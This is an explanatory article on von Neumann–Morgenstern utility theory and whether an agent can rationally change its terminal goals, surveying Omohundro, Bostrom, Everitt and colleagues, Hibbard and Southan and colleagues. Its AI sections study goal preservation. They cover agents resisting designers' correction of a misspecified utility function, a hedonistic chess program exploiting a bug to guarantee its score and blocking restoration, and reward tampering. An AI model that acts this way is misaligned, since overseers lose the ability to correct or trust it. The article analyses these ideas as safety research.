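# Rational change of terminal goals under von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theory

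## The vNM theorem and the puzzle it raises

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. An agent that follows it assigns each possible outcome a number, called its utility, and chooses the option with the highest probability-weighted sum of utilities. Economists use the theory to model consumers and investors, and philosophers use it to describe how a person's wants, beliefs and choices ought to fit together. The theory owes much of its standing to a theorem by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern (vNM), whose *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* appeared in 1944.

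An expected-utility maximiser starts from its goals and works out what to do. People sometimes also reconsider their goals. A lawyer who has wanted a partnership more than anything may decide, after much reflection, that it was never worth wanting, and stop wanting it. This doesn't seem strange in a person, but it is much less clear how an expected-utility maximiser could rationally do the same, since it can only judge a change of goals by the goals it already has.

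### Preferences and lotteries

An agent prefers A to B when it regards A as the better choice, and is indifferent between them when it ranks them equally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains a person's choices, while a view popular among economists equates preference with choice itself.

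A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The encyclopedia's example uses holidays in Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff. For someone who likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, one lottery might offer a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. A guaranteed holiday in Bangkok is also a lottery, with a single outcome of probability 1. The outcomes of a lottery may themselves be lotteries.

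The theory includes lotteries because a ranking of outcomes contains too little information. Early in the twentieth century, the economist Vilfredo Pareto and other "ordinalists" argued that choices reveal only the order of a person's preferences. Wolfgang Schwarz gives an example in his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. If you choose tea over coffee and coffee over milk, the utilities 3, 2 and 1 fit your choices, but so do 100, 0 and −8. If order were all we had, expected utility could not reliably rank gambles, because averages depend on the numbers. For example, an even chance of outcomes with utilities 2 and 4 averages 3, and an even chance of outcomes with utilities 0 and 5 averages 2.5. But if we raise the 5 to 10, which does not change the order of the four outcomes, the second gamble has the higher average.

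Frank Ramsey found the solution in 1926, and von Neumann later rediscovered it. A person's choices between risky options, unlike choices between sure things, show how far apart the outcomes are in that person's preferences as well as their order.

### The four axioms

Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave four axioms that an agent's preferences between lotteries must satisfy for this method to work. Below, A ≽ B means that the agent finds A at least as good as B, and pA + (1−p)C is the lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.

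An agent satisfies *completeness* if, for any two lotteries A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A (or both, if it is indifferent). An investor can usually compare two similar portfolios. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it is harder to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty.

*Transitivity* holds if A ≽ B and B ≽ C imply A ≽ C. Someone who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam should prefer Cardiff to Amsterdam. The usual defence of this axiom is the money pump. If you prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a trader can charge you a penny for each swap to an option you prefer, until you have your original option back and have lost three pence. Schwarz shows that this scheme fails against a customer who foresees all of it, since that customer would make one trade and then stop. He also shows that a different sequence of offers would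 lead even this customer to pay a penny and get nothing in return.

*Continuity* requires that if A ≽ B ≽ C, there is some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between B for certain and the lottery pA + (1−p)C. This means no outcome is so bad that the agent would refuse every gamble containing it, however small the chance. Many people who say they would never risk their lives for $10 would cross a road to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

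*Independence* is the condition that A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C, for any C and any p above zero. The choice between two lotteries should not depend on what they have in common. *Why you must maximize expected utility*, an essay from the online forum LessWrong, gives an example. You can bet on heads for a possible $10,000 or on tails for a possible $100, and there is a 3% chance that the organiser cancels the game whichever way you bet. You would bet on heads if the game were certain to go ahead, and the chance of cancellation is no reason to switch.

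Independence is the most disputed of the four. The French economist Maurice Allais devised the standard case against it, which Schwarz presents with an urn of 80 red balls, 19 green and 1 blue:

| | Red (80%) | Green (19%) | Blue (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | £0 | £1000 | £1000 |
| Lottery B | £0 | £1200 | £0 |
| Lottery C | £1000 | £1000 | £1000 |
| Lottery D | £1000 | £1200 | £0 |

Many people prefer B to A, because they will probably get nothing either way and may as well try for the larger prize. The same people prefer C to D, because C is a sure £1000. No utility function fits both preferences. Each pair of lotteries has the same prize in the red column, so that column cancels when we compare their expected utilities. Preferring C to D then requires 0.20 × u(£1000) to be greater than 0.19 × u(£1200) + 0.01 × u(£0), while preferring B to A requires it to be smaller.

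Some theorists conclude that these people are irrational, and others that rationality does not require independence. A popular compromise is to describe the outcomes more fully. Getting nothing after turning down a sure £1000 is a different outcome from getting nothing when one expected nothing, because it is more frustrating. Once the descriptions include that frustration, the conflict with independence disappears. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the worry that, with enough redescription, any behaviour would pass as rational. But some of this detail is unavoidable. The LessWrong essay defines an outcome as everything about the world that matters to the agent's terminal values, and nothing else. So if an agent cares about what kind of person it will become, or which goals it will have next year, those facts belong in the outcomes too.

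### What the theorem establishes

The theorem is an equivalence. An agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, assigning a number to each outcome, such that the agent always ranks lotteries by expected utility:

EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₙu(Oₙ)

where O₁ to Oₙ are the possible outcomes of lottery L and p₁ to pₙ their probabilities.

The proof constructs the utility function from the agent's preferences. By completeness and transitivity, the agent can rank the outcomes from worst to best. The worst gets utility 0 and the best gets utility 1. By continuity, for each outcome in between there is a probability p such that the agent is indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. That outcome's utility is p. If our holidaymaker is indifferent between Bangkok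 and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has utility 3/4.

Now take any other lottery, say an even chance of Bangkok or Cardiff. By independence one can swap the Bangkok prize for its equivalent gamble without making the whole any better or worse. What remains is a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam only, with a chance of Cardiff equal to 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.875, and that figure is the expected utility of the original lottery. Every lottery reduces to some chance of the best outcome in this way, and the agent prefers the higher chance. (The last step assumes that the agent cares only about the overall chances and not about how many draws produce them. Schwarz lists this as a fifth axiom, while the encyclopedia treats it as a technical assumption.)

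The choice of 0 and 1 for the end points was arbitrary. If we had given Amsterdam 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would have had to be 4, three quarters of the way up. In general, if u represents an agent's preferences, so does a × u + b for any positive number a and any number b, and no other function does. Schwarz compares utility with temperature. Ten degrees Celsius is 50 degrees Fahrenheit and 20 is 68, so calling one day twice as warm as another is meaningless, but the larger of two rises in temperature is the same on both scales.

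It follows that utility has no absolute level, and that we cannot compare two people's utilities without some further assumption. Suppose you and I rank the three holidays alike and are both indifferent between Bangkok and the 3/4 chance of Cardiff. Under the theorem, we then have the same utility functions. Yet I may love Cardiff, while you merely dislike it less than the other two.

The theorem guarantees only that some utility function fits the agent's preferences, and an agent can have such preferences without ever calculating utilities. The claim that a rational agent maximises expected utility, where utility measures what it really wants, requires two more premises, which Schwarz states separately. The first is that rational preferences satisfy the axioms, and the second is that the function built from those preferences is the agent's true utility function. Both are philosophical claims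 that the theorem does not prove.

### Terminal and instrumental goals

An instrumental goal is something an agent wants because they believe it will help them get something else. In Schwarz's example, you want a hammer because you want to hang up a picture. A terminal goal, or final end, is something an agent wants for its own sake. Having the picture on the wall may be a terminal goal, or it may be a means to something further, such as a pleasant room.

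Instrumental goals depend on beliefs. Suppose a hung picture has utility 1 and a bare wall has utility 0. If you think a hammer would give you a 90% chance of hanging the picture, having the hammer is worth 0.9 to you. If you then discover that the wall is concrete and the chance falls to 5%, the hammer is worth only 0.05. You now barely want the hammer, but what you ultimately care about hasn't changed. Much of what people describe as changing their minds about what they want is of this sort, and expected utility theory handles it easily.

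A change of terminal goals is different, because the utilities of fully described outcomes represent terminal goals. The theorem provides a test for such a change. An agent's terminal goals have changed only if its new utility function, defined over the same fully described outcomes as the old one, ranks some pair of lotteries differently. An agent that multiplies all its utilities by four and adds one therefore has the same goals as before.

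The axioms leave almost entirely open which terminal goals an agent should have. They rule out certain patterns of preference, such as cycles, but do not specify what is worth wanting. Schwarz gives the example of a person in an abusive relationship whose strongest desire is to please her partner. Her actions may serve that desire very well, and her utility function must include it to represent what motivates her. One can still hold that she ought to want something else, but that criticism has to come from outside the theory, which the encyclopedia describes as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside the question of which desires are appropriate.

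### An updating rule for beliefs and none for utilities

Decision theorists do have a settled view of how an agent should change its beliefs. It should use conditionalisation, which applies Bayes' theorem. When the agent learns new evidence, its new degree of belief in a hypothesis should equal its old degree of belief in that hypothesis given the evidence.

An example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma shows how this rule can reverse a decision without changing any utilities. A woman is deciding whether to live on a boat or stay in her home town, and she doesn't know whether the boat is seaworthy. Suppose (the figures are invented) that life on an undamaged boat has utility 1 for her, life on a storm-damaged boat 0, and life as usual 0.7, and that she thinks it 60% likely that the boat is sound. Moving has an expected utility of 0.6, so she stays. Then a surveyor gives the boat a clean report.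 Surveyors give clean reports on 90% of sound boats and 30% of unsound ones, so by Bayes' theorem the probability that hers is sound rises to 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.12), or about 82%. Moving now has an expected utility of about 0.82, so she should buy the boat.

But suppose that no surveyor comes, and that she instead spends the winter thinking about her life and finds that being at sea no longer matters to her. The utility of life on an undamaged boat drops from 1 to 0.4. This change also affects what she should do, and the theory determines how. But the theory has no rule for whether her utility should have changed at all, or whether 0.4 was the right new value.

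Strictly speaking, conditionalisation is not part of the vNM theorem either, since the theorem takes the probabilities of its lotteries as given. It belongs to the wider theory, in which agents act on their own degrees of belief. One argument for it there uses a result that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. Good showed that an agent that updates by conditionalisation can never expect to lose by looking at free evidence before it decides. It is hard to see how to prove anything similar for utilities, because Good's result uses one fixed utility function to compare deciding with the evidence and deciding without it. If the utility function itself changes, there is no longer an agreed measure of gain.

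### Two readings of the puzzle

Suppose an agent currently has utility function u and can do something (take a drug, study a subject, make new friends) that would change its utility function to v. The advice to maximise expected utility can be read in two ways, which give opposite answers about whether the agent should do it.

On the first reading, the agent evaluates the change from u to v by u, as it does everything else. After the change it would pursue what v ranks highly, and would usually achieve less of what u ranks highly. So it should refuse this change and, for the same reason, nearly every other change of terminal goals. This is the argument for goal preservation, the claim that a rational agent will normally keep its terminal goals because keeping them serves those goals.

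On the second reading, the agent should aim at high utility by any means, including changing its utility function. A change is then rational whenever v would be better satisfied than u would have been. There is some common sense in this, since people do advise a friend who is miserable over an unreachable ambition to find something else to want. Schwarz raises the same idea in an exercise. You must order tonight's drinks in advance, and can have none, one or two. While sober, you would rather have one than none or two, but after one drink you often want another. By your present desires, you should order one. If the desires that count are those you will have as a result of your choice, ordering one looks worse, because it may well leave you wanting a second drink you cannot have.

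The second reading requires a common scale for u and v, because "better satisfied" has no meaning across two utility functions without one. Suppose u gives the agent's prospects without the change a score of 10, and v gives its prospects with the change a score of 20. Dividing v by ten lowers the second score to 2, below the first, yet the new function represents exactly the same goals. Comparisons between two people face the same difficulty. Even with a common scale, the results can be unattractive. If every function runs from 0 for its worst outcome to 1 for its best, the agent can get a perfect score by coming to want, above all else, whatever was going to happen anyway, which few people would call a rational change of goals.

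The first reading avoids this measurement problem because it uses only u for scoring. But it seems to imply that the lawyer was irrational to give up on her partnership, as was almost everyone who has ever decided against a final end they once held. One might defend her by saying that she had a higher goal all along, perhaps to want only what is worth wanting, and that the change served this goal. That may well be true. But the higher goal is then the standard, and we can ask whether she could ever rationally give that up too. Appealing to a still higher goal raises the same question again.

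Philosophers and decision theorists have answered the puzzle in three main ways. Some accept that an agent should judge a change of goals by its current utility function, and look for circumstances in which adopting a new one would have higher expected utility by that standard. Others argue that the vNM theorem does not address the question, because its axioms relate an agent's preferences to one another at a single time and not to the preferences it has later. Still others reject David Hume's view that reason only serves the ends that desire supplies. They hold that people can reason about what to want for its own sake, by methods that go beyond the theorem.

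## How an agent scores a change to its own utility function

An expected-utility maximiser, human or not, will nearly always refuse a change of goals if it judges the change by its current utility function. Most of the detailed work on this claim comes from artificial intelligence research, because a program that can rewrite its own code could in principle replace its goals in a single step, which a person cannot do.

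### The argument for goal preservation

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that almost all advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions, whatever goals those functions represent. He called this a "drive", meaning a tendency that such systems will have unless their designers explicitly counteract it.

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture on that paper, Omohundro (2009) explained why an agent should be especially careful about changing itself. Most actions affect one situation, but a change to the agent's own software affects everything it does afterwards. A faster algorithm makes the agent better at pursuing its goal for the rest of its existence, but a small alteration to the goal could make it behave badly, by its present standard, for just as long. He imagined a malicious arsonist persuading an agent that loves books to want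 to burn them, after which the agent would work against what it used to care about.

An agent can have reason to reject a new goal even if it isn't the opposite of the old one. Omohundro's later text *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a robot that values only playing chess. The robot would resist a change to its utility function that made it also value playing checkers, because it would then play less chess.

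Nick Bostrom gave the same argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) under the name "goal-content integrity". An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it keeps them, because it will then continue to work towards them. It therefore has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to them. Bostrom restricted the argument to final goals, since an agent should change its instrumental goals whenever it learns that something else would serve its final goals better.

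Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge that willpower might resist. People fill in their tax returns to stay out of trouble, not because they have a drive to do so. Similarly, an agent can protect its goals without feeling attached to them, as it only has to predict what would happen if it lost them.

He also thought that preserving goals was in one sense more fundamental than staying alive. Suppose a program can make exact copies of itself. It loses little if one copy is destroyed, because the others will carry on with the same goals. If all the copies survive but want something different, its original goals have nobody left to pursue them. (For humans the order often seems to be the reverse, but Bostrom put this down to the fact that most of us want to survive for its own sake.)

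The best-known illustration comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the LessWrong article *Preference stability* sets it out step by step. Gandhi does not want people to be murdered, and you offer him a pill that he knows would make him want to kill. He predicts that if he took it, he would murder people and more people would die. He regards those deaths as bad, so he refuses. It makes no difference that he would be pleased with the outcome after taking the pill, because he judges it by the values he has when he decides.

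The argument works as long as Gandhi cares about the victims, even if he doesn't value his own peaceful character. It also works if his goal is bad. If he swallowed the pill by accident and you then offered him an antidote, he would have the same kind of reason to refuse it, because taking it would mean fewer murders.

Stated generally, the argument has a simple mathematical core. Suppose an agent with utility function u can keep u or adopt v. Suppose also that it will face the same set of options later either way, and will pick whichever option its utility function then ranks highest. Call u's favourite option x and v's favourite option y. Then

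u(x) ≥ u(y)

because x is, by definition, the best option according to u. So u never scores adopting v above keeping u, and it scores adopting v lower whenever the two functions would lead to choices that u does not rank equally.

The argument depends on the agent having the same options whether or not it changes its utility function. Omohundro and Bostrom both allowed exceptions when merely having a particular utility function affects the outcome, for example because other agents can read it and respond. The argument also requires a goal that extends into the future. An agent that cares only about what happens before noon has no reason, under its current utility function, to care what it will want in the afternoon.

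### A worked example with paperclips and staples

Suppose an agent has enough wire for 100 paperclips, and its utility function u counts only paperclips. Its machine can also make staples, which take half as much wire each. The agent can adopt a new utility function v, which counts paperclips plus staples.

To score this change, the agent must first predict what it would do after making it. With u, it would turn all the wire into 100 clips. With v, each clip would use the wire for two staples, so if it made c clips it could also make 200 − 2c staples, for a total of 200 − c items. That total is highest when c is zero, so the agent would make 200 staples and no clips, even though clips still have some value under v.

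There are then two outcomes to compare, and two functions that could score them:

| | Keep u: 100 clips, no staples | Adopt v: no clips, 200 staples |
|---|---|---|
| Scored by u | 100 | 0 |
| Scored by v | 100 | 200 |

The agent currently has u, so the first row determines its choice. Keeping u scores 100 and adopting v scores 0, so it keeps u. If it had started with v, it would have used the second row and declined to adopt u. Under each function, keeping that function scores higher than switching, so the agent's decision depends on which one it starts with.

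Scores in the table can be compared only within a row, because u and v have no common scale. The agent's score of 100 for staying as it is comes from u, and its score of 200 for changing comes from v, so the difference doesn't show that it would do better to change. If v assigned a tenth of a point to every clip and staple, the agent would make the same 200 staples but score them at only 20. Comparisons within a row would still hold, because rescaling a function doesn't change the order of its own scores.

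The example also shows that adding a new goal isn't always a loss. Suppose the agent is offered a third function, which gives three points for a clip and one for a staple. Making c clips and using the rest of the wire for staples scores 3c + 200 − 2c, or 200 + c, which is highest when c is 100. An agent with this function would therefore make 100 clips, as it would with u. Because the agent does the same thing in both futures, u gives each a score of 100, and the agent has no reason to seek or refuse the change.

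### A formal model of self-modification

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, expressed Omohundro's argument mathematically and looked for situations in which it fails. They began with a standard model in which, at each time step, the agent takes an action and the environment returns a *percept*, which is what the agent observes next. The sequence of actions and percepts so far is the *history*. The agent has a belief, which gives the probability of each percept after each history and action, and a *policy*, which picks an action for every history.

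In this model, a utility function gives each history a number from 0 to 1. The agent adds up these numbers over time, discounting later ones by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step. If γ is 0.9, a utility of 1 counts as 1 at the present step, 0.9 at the next step, and 0.81 at the step after that. An agent that got a utility of 1 at every step forever would have a total of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 in this case.

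Everitt and colleagues then let the agent modify itself, by giving every action two parts:

aₜ = (wₜ, uₜ₊₁)

Here wₜ is an ordinary action in the world, such as bending a piece of wire, and uₜ₊₁ is the utility function the agent will have at the next step. The agent can keep its goals by selecting its current utility function. If it selects a different one, it will follow a policy that is optimal for the new function from the next step onwards.

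In another version of the model, the action selects the next policy directly instead of the next utility function. The two versions are almost equivalent, partly because any policy is optimal for some utility function.

The model deliberately overestimates how freely real agents could rewrite their goals. The purpose is to find agents that would not make a harmful change even if they could make any change at any time. If such an agent is safe, so is one with fewer opportunities to change its goals.

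One example is an intelligent program that plays chess through a text interface. It submits moves and receives back the state of the board and a reward between 0 and 1, which depends on whether its moves are legal and on who has just won. Its initial utility function equals the latest reward, and its designer hopes it will maximise this by finding good moves. But because of a bug in the interface, the agent can submit a certain command instead of a move and replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it does so depends on how it values its options.

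### Three ways to value the future

An agent that plans ahead needs a value function, which estimates how good each action is, counting its later consequences. Everitt and colleagues compared three such functions. In each formula below, Q is the value of taking action aₜ after the history so far, E is the average over possible percepts, weighted by the agent's beliefs, and h′ is the history one step later. V(h′, π) is the value of following policy π from h′ onward, which the agent calculates by applying the same formula at each later step.

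Hedonistic: Q = E[uₜ₊₁(h′) + γV(h′, π)]

Ignorant: Q = E[uₜ(h′) + γV(h′, π)]

Realistic: Q = E[uₜ(h′) + γV(h′, πₜ₊₁)]

The formulas differ in only two places, one of which is the utility function used to score the future. A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the function it will have just adopted at that point. Ignorant and realistic agents score the whole future with their current function, uₜ, however often they expect to change it.

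The other difference is the policy the agent expects to follow. An ignorant agent assumes that it will keep following its current policy π, even if it is about to adopt a utility function that would make it act differently. A realistic agent predicts that it will follow πₜ₊₁, the policy its action has just selected. The hedonistic formula also uses π, but Everitt and colleagues point out that their result about hedonistic agents would hold with πₜ₊₁ instead.

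We can apply all three to the agent with the wire. To keep the numbers simple, ignore the discounting and the limit of 1 on utilities:

| | Value of keeping u | Value of adopting v | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 100 | 200 | Adopts v |
| Ignorant | 100 | 100 | Either |
| Realistic | 100 | 0 | Keeps u |

The hedonistic agent plans to adopt v, make 200 staples and score them by v. The ignorant agent believes that it would go on making clips after adopting v, so it expects to lose nothing by the change. If it adopts v for some trivial reason, it will make 200 staples, which are worth zero under u. Only the realistic agent reaches the answer that Omohundro and Bostrom expected.

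The hedonistic value function corresponds to the view that an agent should aim for high utility by any means, including changing its utility function. It makes the diagonal comparison between 100 and 200. This comparison requires a common scale, which the model provides by keeping every utility function between 0 and 1. That restriction is convenient for writing software but has no basis in the vNM theorem.

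### What the theorems prove

The first of Everitt and colleagues' three main theorems states that a policy of always switching to a utility function that returns 1 for every history is optimal for hedonistic agents, whatever they do in the world. No utility function in the model can return more than 1, so no policy can have a hedonistic value above 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). An agent that always switches to the constant function reaches this maximum.

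A hedonistic chess program would therefore use the bug. It could then play any moves, or none, and would only need to prevent anyone from restoring its old utility function. Everitt and colleagues suggest that in the worst case, such an agent would care only about surviving to keep enjoying its perfect score, and might be very hard to stop. In a milder case, it would not care whether anyone shut it down. They leave open what would determine which case occurs.

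A hedonistic agent would regard a utility function that returns 1 for everything as the best it could have, and one that returns 0 for everything as the worst. Yet under the vNM theorem both functions represent the same preferences, namely complete indifference between outcomes, because subtracting 1 from every utility leaves the preferences unchanged. If the numbers stand for something more than preference, such as how satisfied the agent feels, the hedonistic agent may have a coherent aim, but it is maximising satisfaction rather than utility in the vNM sense.

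Everitt and colleagues proved that an ignorant agent gives the same value to two policies that differ only in which self-modification they select at one point. The values are equal because every term in the formula is the same for both policies. The next percept has the same probabilities because it depends on the agent's world action, not on its modification. The current utility function scores the result in both cases. The agent also predicts its later actions from its original policy, which does not take account of the modification.

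An ignorant agent does not foresee how its actions will change its own future decisions, so it has no reason to prefer leaving itself alone to changing itself disastrously, and it might do either. Everitt and colleagues think this fault is typical of agents whose designers treated them as separate from the world and therefore immune to their own actions. One of their examples is a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer, which amounts to a change of policy. An ignorant rover would account for the damage to the rock but not for any damage to its future decisions.

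The theorem about realistic agents is the formal counterpart of the goal-preservation argument. Suppose an agent starts with utility function u₁ and a policy π₁ that is optimal by the realistic value function. It may then select new policies π₂, π₃ and so on. The theorem states that at every later step t, and for every history h that the agent actually reaches,

Q₁(h, πₜ(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h))

where Q₁ is the realistic value according to u₁. In words, whatever policy the agent has by then, it will act just as well by its original utility function as its original policy would have.

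The proof proceeds one step at a time. The first action is optimal by u₁ because we assumed that π₁ is. At a later step, if the agent's choices have been optimal by u₁ so far, it might consider selecting a policy that would act badly by u₁ after one particular percept. It could instead select π₁ and take the same action in the world. π₁ would do strictly better after that percept and at least as well after every other. Since the agent gives every percept a probability above zero, selecting π₁ has the higher expected value, so the agent will not select the other policy. The same reasoning applies to each later step.

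(There is a technical gap to close first. An agent with infinitely many utility functions to choose from might always be able to find a slightly better one, and then no choice would be optimal. Everitt and colleagues prove separately that an optimal policy always exists, and that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself.)

A realistic chess program would not use the bug. It would predict that, with a perfect score guaranteed, it would have no reason to play well and would win fewer games. Its current utility function gives that future a low value.

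The theorem still allows a realistic agent to rewrite its code to save computing time, or to adopt a function such as the one that gives three points for a clip and one for a staple, as long as its actions would score equally well under u₁. The agent could also choose a policy that would behave badly after histories it will never reach. This is why Everitt and colleagues conclude that all optimal policies are only "essentially" non-modifying.

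The theorem also protects only the utility function. The chess program's function depends on the rewards it receives, so even a realistic program might tamper with the chess software to get high rewards for lost games. Omohundro describes a similar case, in which a robot has an internal register that counts its wins. If its utility function rewards a high number in the register, the robot can increase the number and stop playing without changing its utility function. If the function refers to games won in the world, the robot no longer has this incentive.

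These theorems give less support than it may seem to the view that an agent *should* judge changes by its current utility function. Everitt and colleagues measure every agent's performance by u₁, on the assumption that u₁ captures what the designers want. By that measure the hedonistic agent can do arbitrarily badly, but it does perfectly by its own value function. They acknowledge that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological", since the realistic value function is simply a way of computing expected u₁-utility. They show that an agent may lose its goals unless it both predicts how self-modification would change its later choices and scores the resulting future by its current utility function.

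### Hibbard's earlier result

Hibbard had already proved a version of the claim in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). He had designed utility functions that gave an agent no reason to deceive itself by tampering with its own observations, and then asked whether the agent might change its utility function first and tamper anyway.

At every step, Hibbard's agent chooses an action together with the policy it will use next. It picks the pair with the highest expected value under its current utility function, taking into account what the new policy would do. This is equivalent to maximizing the realistic value function. Hibbard proved that such an agent will keep its policy, and with it its utility function and discount factor, if it switches policies only for a strict improvement.

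He argued by contradiction. Suppose that after some action a different policy would do strictly better than the agent's own. Then it must do strictly better after at least one observation, since otherwise its average could not be higher. The utility already received at that point is the same for both policies, so the advantage must come from the next pair of action and policy that the other policy selects. But the agent's own policy, by definition, selects the best pair available, so the other policy cannot do better.

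Hibbard's agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement, so if its current policy ties with another for the highest value, it keeps the current one. Hibbard thought this reasonable because the agent would gain nothing from the trouble of modifying itself. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had already built the same condition into his Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the new code would be better according to its present utility function.

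Everitt and colleagues pointed out that this makes Hibbard's result weaker than it looks, because he showed only that one optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified, not that every optimal policy does. His conclusion holds even for ignorant agents. The ignorant agent with the wire assigns 100 both to keeping u and to adopting v. If we tell it to keep its current utility function whenever there is a tie, it will keep u, but only because of that instruction. Everitt and colleagues' own theorem needs no such instruction, because a realistic agent's options tie only when they serve u₁ equally well, so it can break ties in any way.

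Another of Hibbard's observations helps explain why beliefs and goals behave so differently in these models. An agent chooses better beliefs by checking which account of the environment fits its past observations, not by predicting what would happen if it adopted them. His result therefore doesn't imply that an agent would refuse to improve its beliefs, even though it evaluates all its prospects with the beliefs it has. But the agent has to evaluate a change of utility function by looking forward, and in his model it can only do this with its present function. No past observation in the model could show that its utility function was mistaken.

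### What the results assume

The theorem about realistic agents assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do. Everitt and colleagues regard relaxing this assumption as an important next step. *Preference stability* makes the related point that less capable agents may want to make only safe improvements to their code but not understand which changes would preserve their goals.

Uncertainty can lead even a careful agent to risk its goals. Suppose the agent with the wire can accept an upgrade that would let it make 200 clips instead of 100, but has a 10% chance of corrupting its utility function so that it makes none. By its current function, the upgrade is worth 0.9 × 200 = 180, against 100 for staying as it is, so the agent should accept. The same is true at any risk below 50%. The agent measures the loss of its goals in paperclips, like everything else, so a large enough benefit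 can outweigh it.

The model also assumes that utilities do not depend on modifications. An agent can care about clips, chess games or murders, but it can't care directly about which utility function it has. This rules out a person who wants to become more compassionate for its own sake, or one who would hate to become cruel even if no one suffered for it. Everitt and colleagues made this assumption for a practical reason. A designer might try to stop an agent from changing its goals by making self-modification itself undesirable to it, but this penalty might also discourage useful rewrites, such as those that make a program faster, and the theorem shows that it is unnecessary.

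The agent's beliefs must also be independent of its modifications. After a given history of actions and percepts, it must expect the same future percepts whichever utility functions it has selected along the way. This rules out anyone else looking inside the agent and rewarding or punishing it for its goals. Everitt and colleagues treat this as mainly a technical assumption, reasonable if the agent's internals are secure, but it has large consequences. Together with the assumption about utilities, it ensures that a new utility function can affect the agent's prospects only through what the agent goes on to do. The agent therefore has the same options whether or not it changes its utility function, which excludes the cases in which Omohundro and Bostrom thought a change of goals might be worthwhile.

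These results hold even if the initial utility function is a bad one. If a designer has specified u₁ incorrectly and wants to correct it, a realistic agent will resist. Everitt and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems with such agents. People have an equivalent problem. If the lawyer who wanted a partnership above all else had reasoned like a realistic agent, she would have avoided any reflection that she expected to weaken that ambition, however little the partnership was worth. By this argument, she has a reason to protect her goal while she has it, though some philosophers deny that she would be irrational if she gave it up.

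## Whether giving up a goal is irrational at all

The formal results on goal preservation concern an agent that scores its future by its present utility function. They do not show that every agent that gives up a terminal goal has made a mistake in reasoning. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that an agent can abandon a goal without violating any requirement of instrumental rationality. If they are right, the lawyer who gives up on her partnership need not have reasoned badly about means and ends, even if the change served no higher goal of hers.

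### What instrumental rationality covers

Southan and colleagues distinguish means-rationality from ends-rationality. An agent is means-rational if it takes suitable means to its ends, and ends-rational if it chooses those ends on the basis of reasons. Someone who carefully plans his purchases so that he will own every teaspoon in Belgium is means-rational. Whether he is also ends-rational depends on whether there are reasons to own the teaspoons.

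An ends-rational agent can have excellent reasons to keep a goal. If Gandhi believes murder is wrong, he has a reason not to turn himself into a murderer. But the usual defence of goal preservation cannot rely on such reasons, because Bostrom and Omohundro applied it even to agents with no moral beliefs. Bostrom also holds the "orthogonality thesis", that an agent of any intelligence could have more or less any final goal. If that is true, we can't assume a very intelligent agent has good reasons for its goals. And an agent that did choose its goals for reasons might find that those reasons favoured a different goal.

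Well-being also can't explain why every agent would be required to keep its goals. Suppose the last person on earth has a terminal goal of holding consistent values, and then gives it up. If consistency was good for him, his life now goes worse, and he has made a mistake about his own interests. But that is a different mistake from choosing bad means, and an artificial agent may have no well-being to lose. Any requirement that every agent keep its goals must therefore come from means-rationality alone.

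### Marian and the button

This case is a simplified version of one in the article. Marian wants a wall to be blue, and painting it will take her two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish the wall. She knows all this. She spends the first day painting and does not press the button. The next morning she no longer cares about the wall, and she leaves it half done.

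According to Southan and colleagues, Marian has not been means-irrational. Their reasoning, applied to her case, goes as follows:

1. Means-rationality requires an agent to take the necessary means to the goals it has.
2. On the first day Marian has the goal, and she takes the means to it by painting.
3. On the second day she does not paint, but she no longer has the goal, so means-rationality does not require her to paint.
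4. There is therefore no time at which she fails to take a required means to a goal she has.

Suppose a woman wakes on the second day still wanting a blue wall, knows that no one else will paint it, and stays in bed. This is a standard case of means-irrationality, because she has an end and is not taking the means to it. Marian also stays in bed, but she is not irrational in this way because she does not have that end.

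The "timing problem" is the difficulty of saying when Marian is irrational, if she is irrational at all. She leaves the wall unpainted on the second day, but by then she no longer has a goal to neglect.

### Wide-scope and narrow-scope requirements

Philosophers disagree about the exact form of the requirement in step 1. Let E be an end, such as a blue wall, and M something you believe is necessary for E, such as buying paint.

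*Narrow scope:* If you intend E and believe that M is necessary for E, then rationality requires you to intend M.

*Wide scope:* Rationality requires that, if you intend E and believe that M is necessary for E, you intend M.

The narrow-scope and wide-scope readings differ only in where they place the words "rationality requires". On the narrow-scope reading, if you have the end and the belief, you must intend to buy the paint. The wide-scope reading only forbids intending the end and believing the means to be necessary while not intending the means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* lists three ways to escape this combination. You can intend the means, drop the end, or stop believing that the means is necessary.

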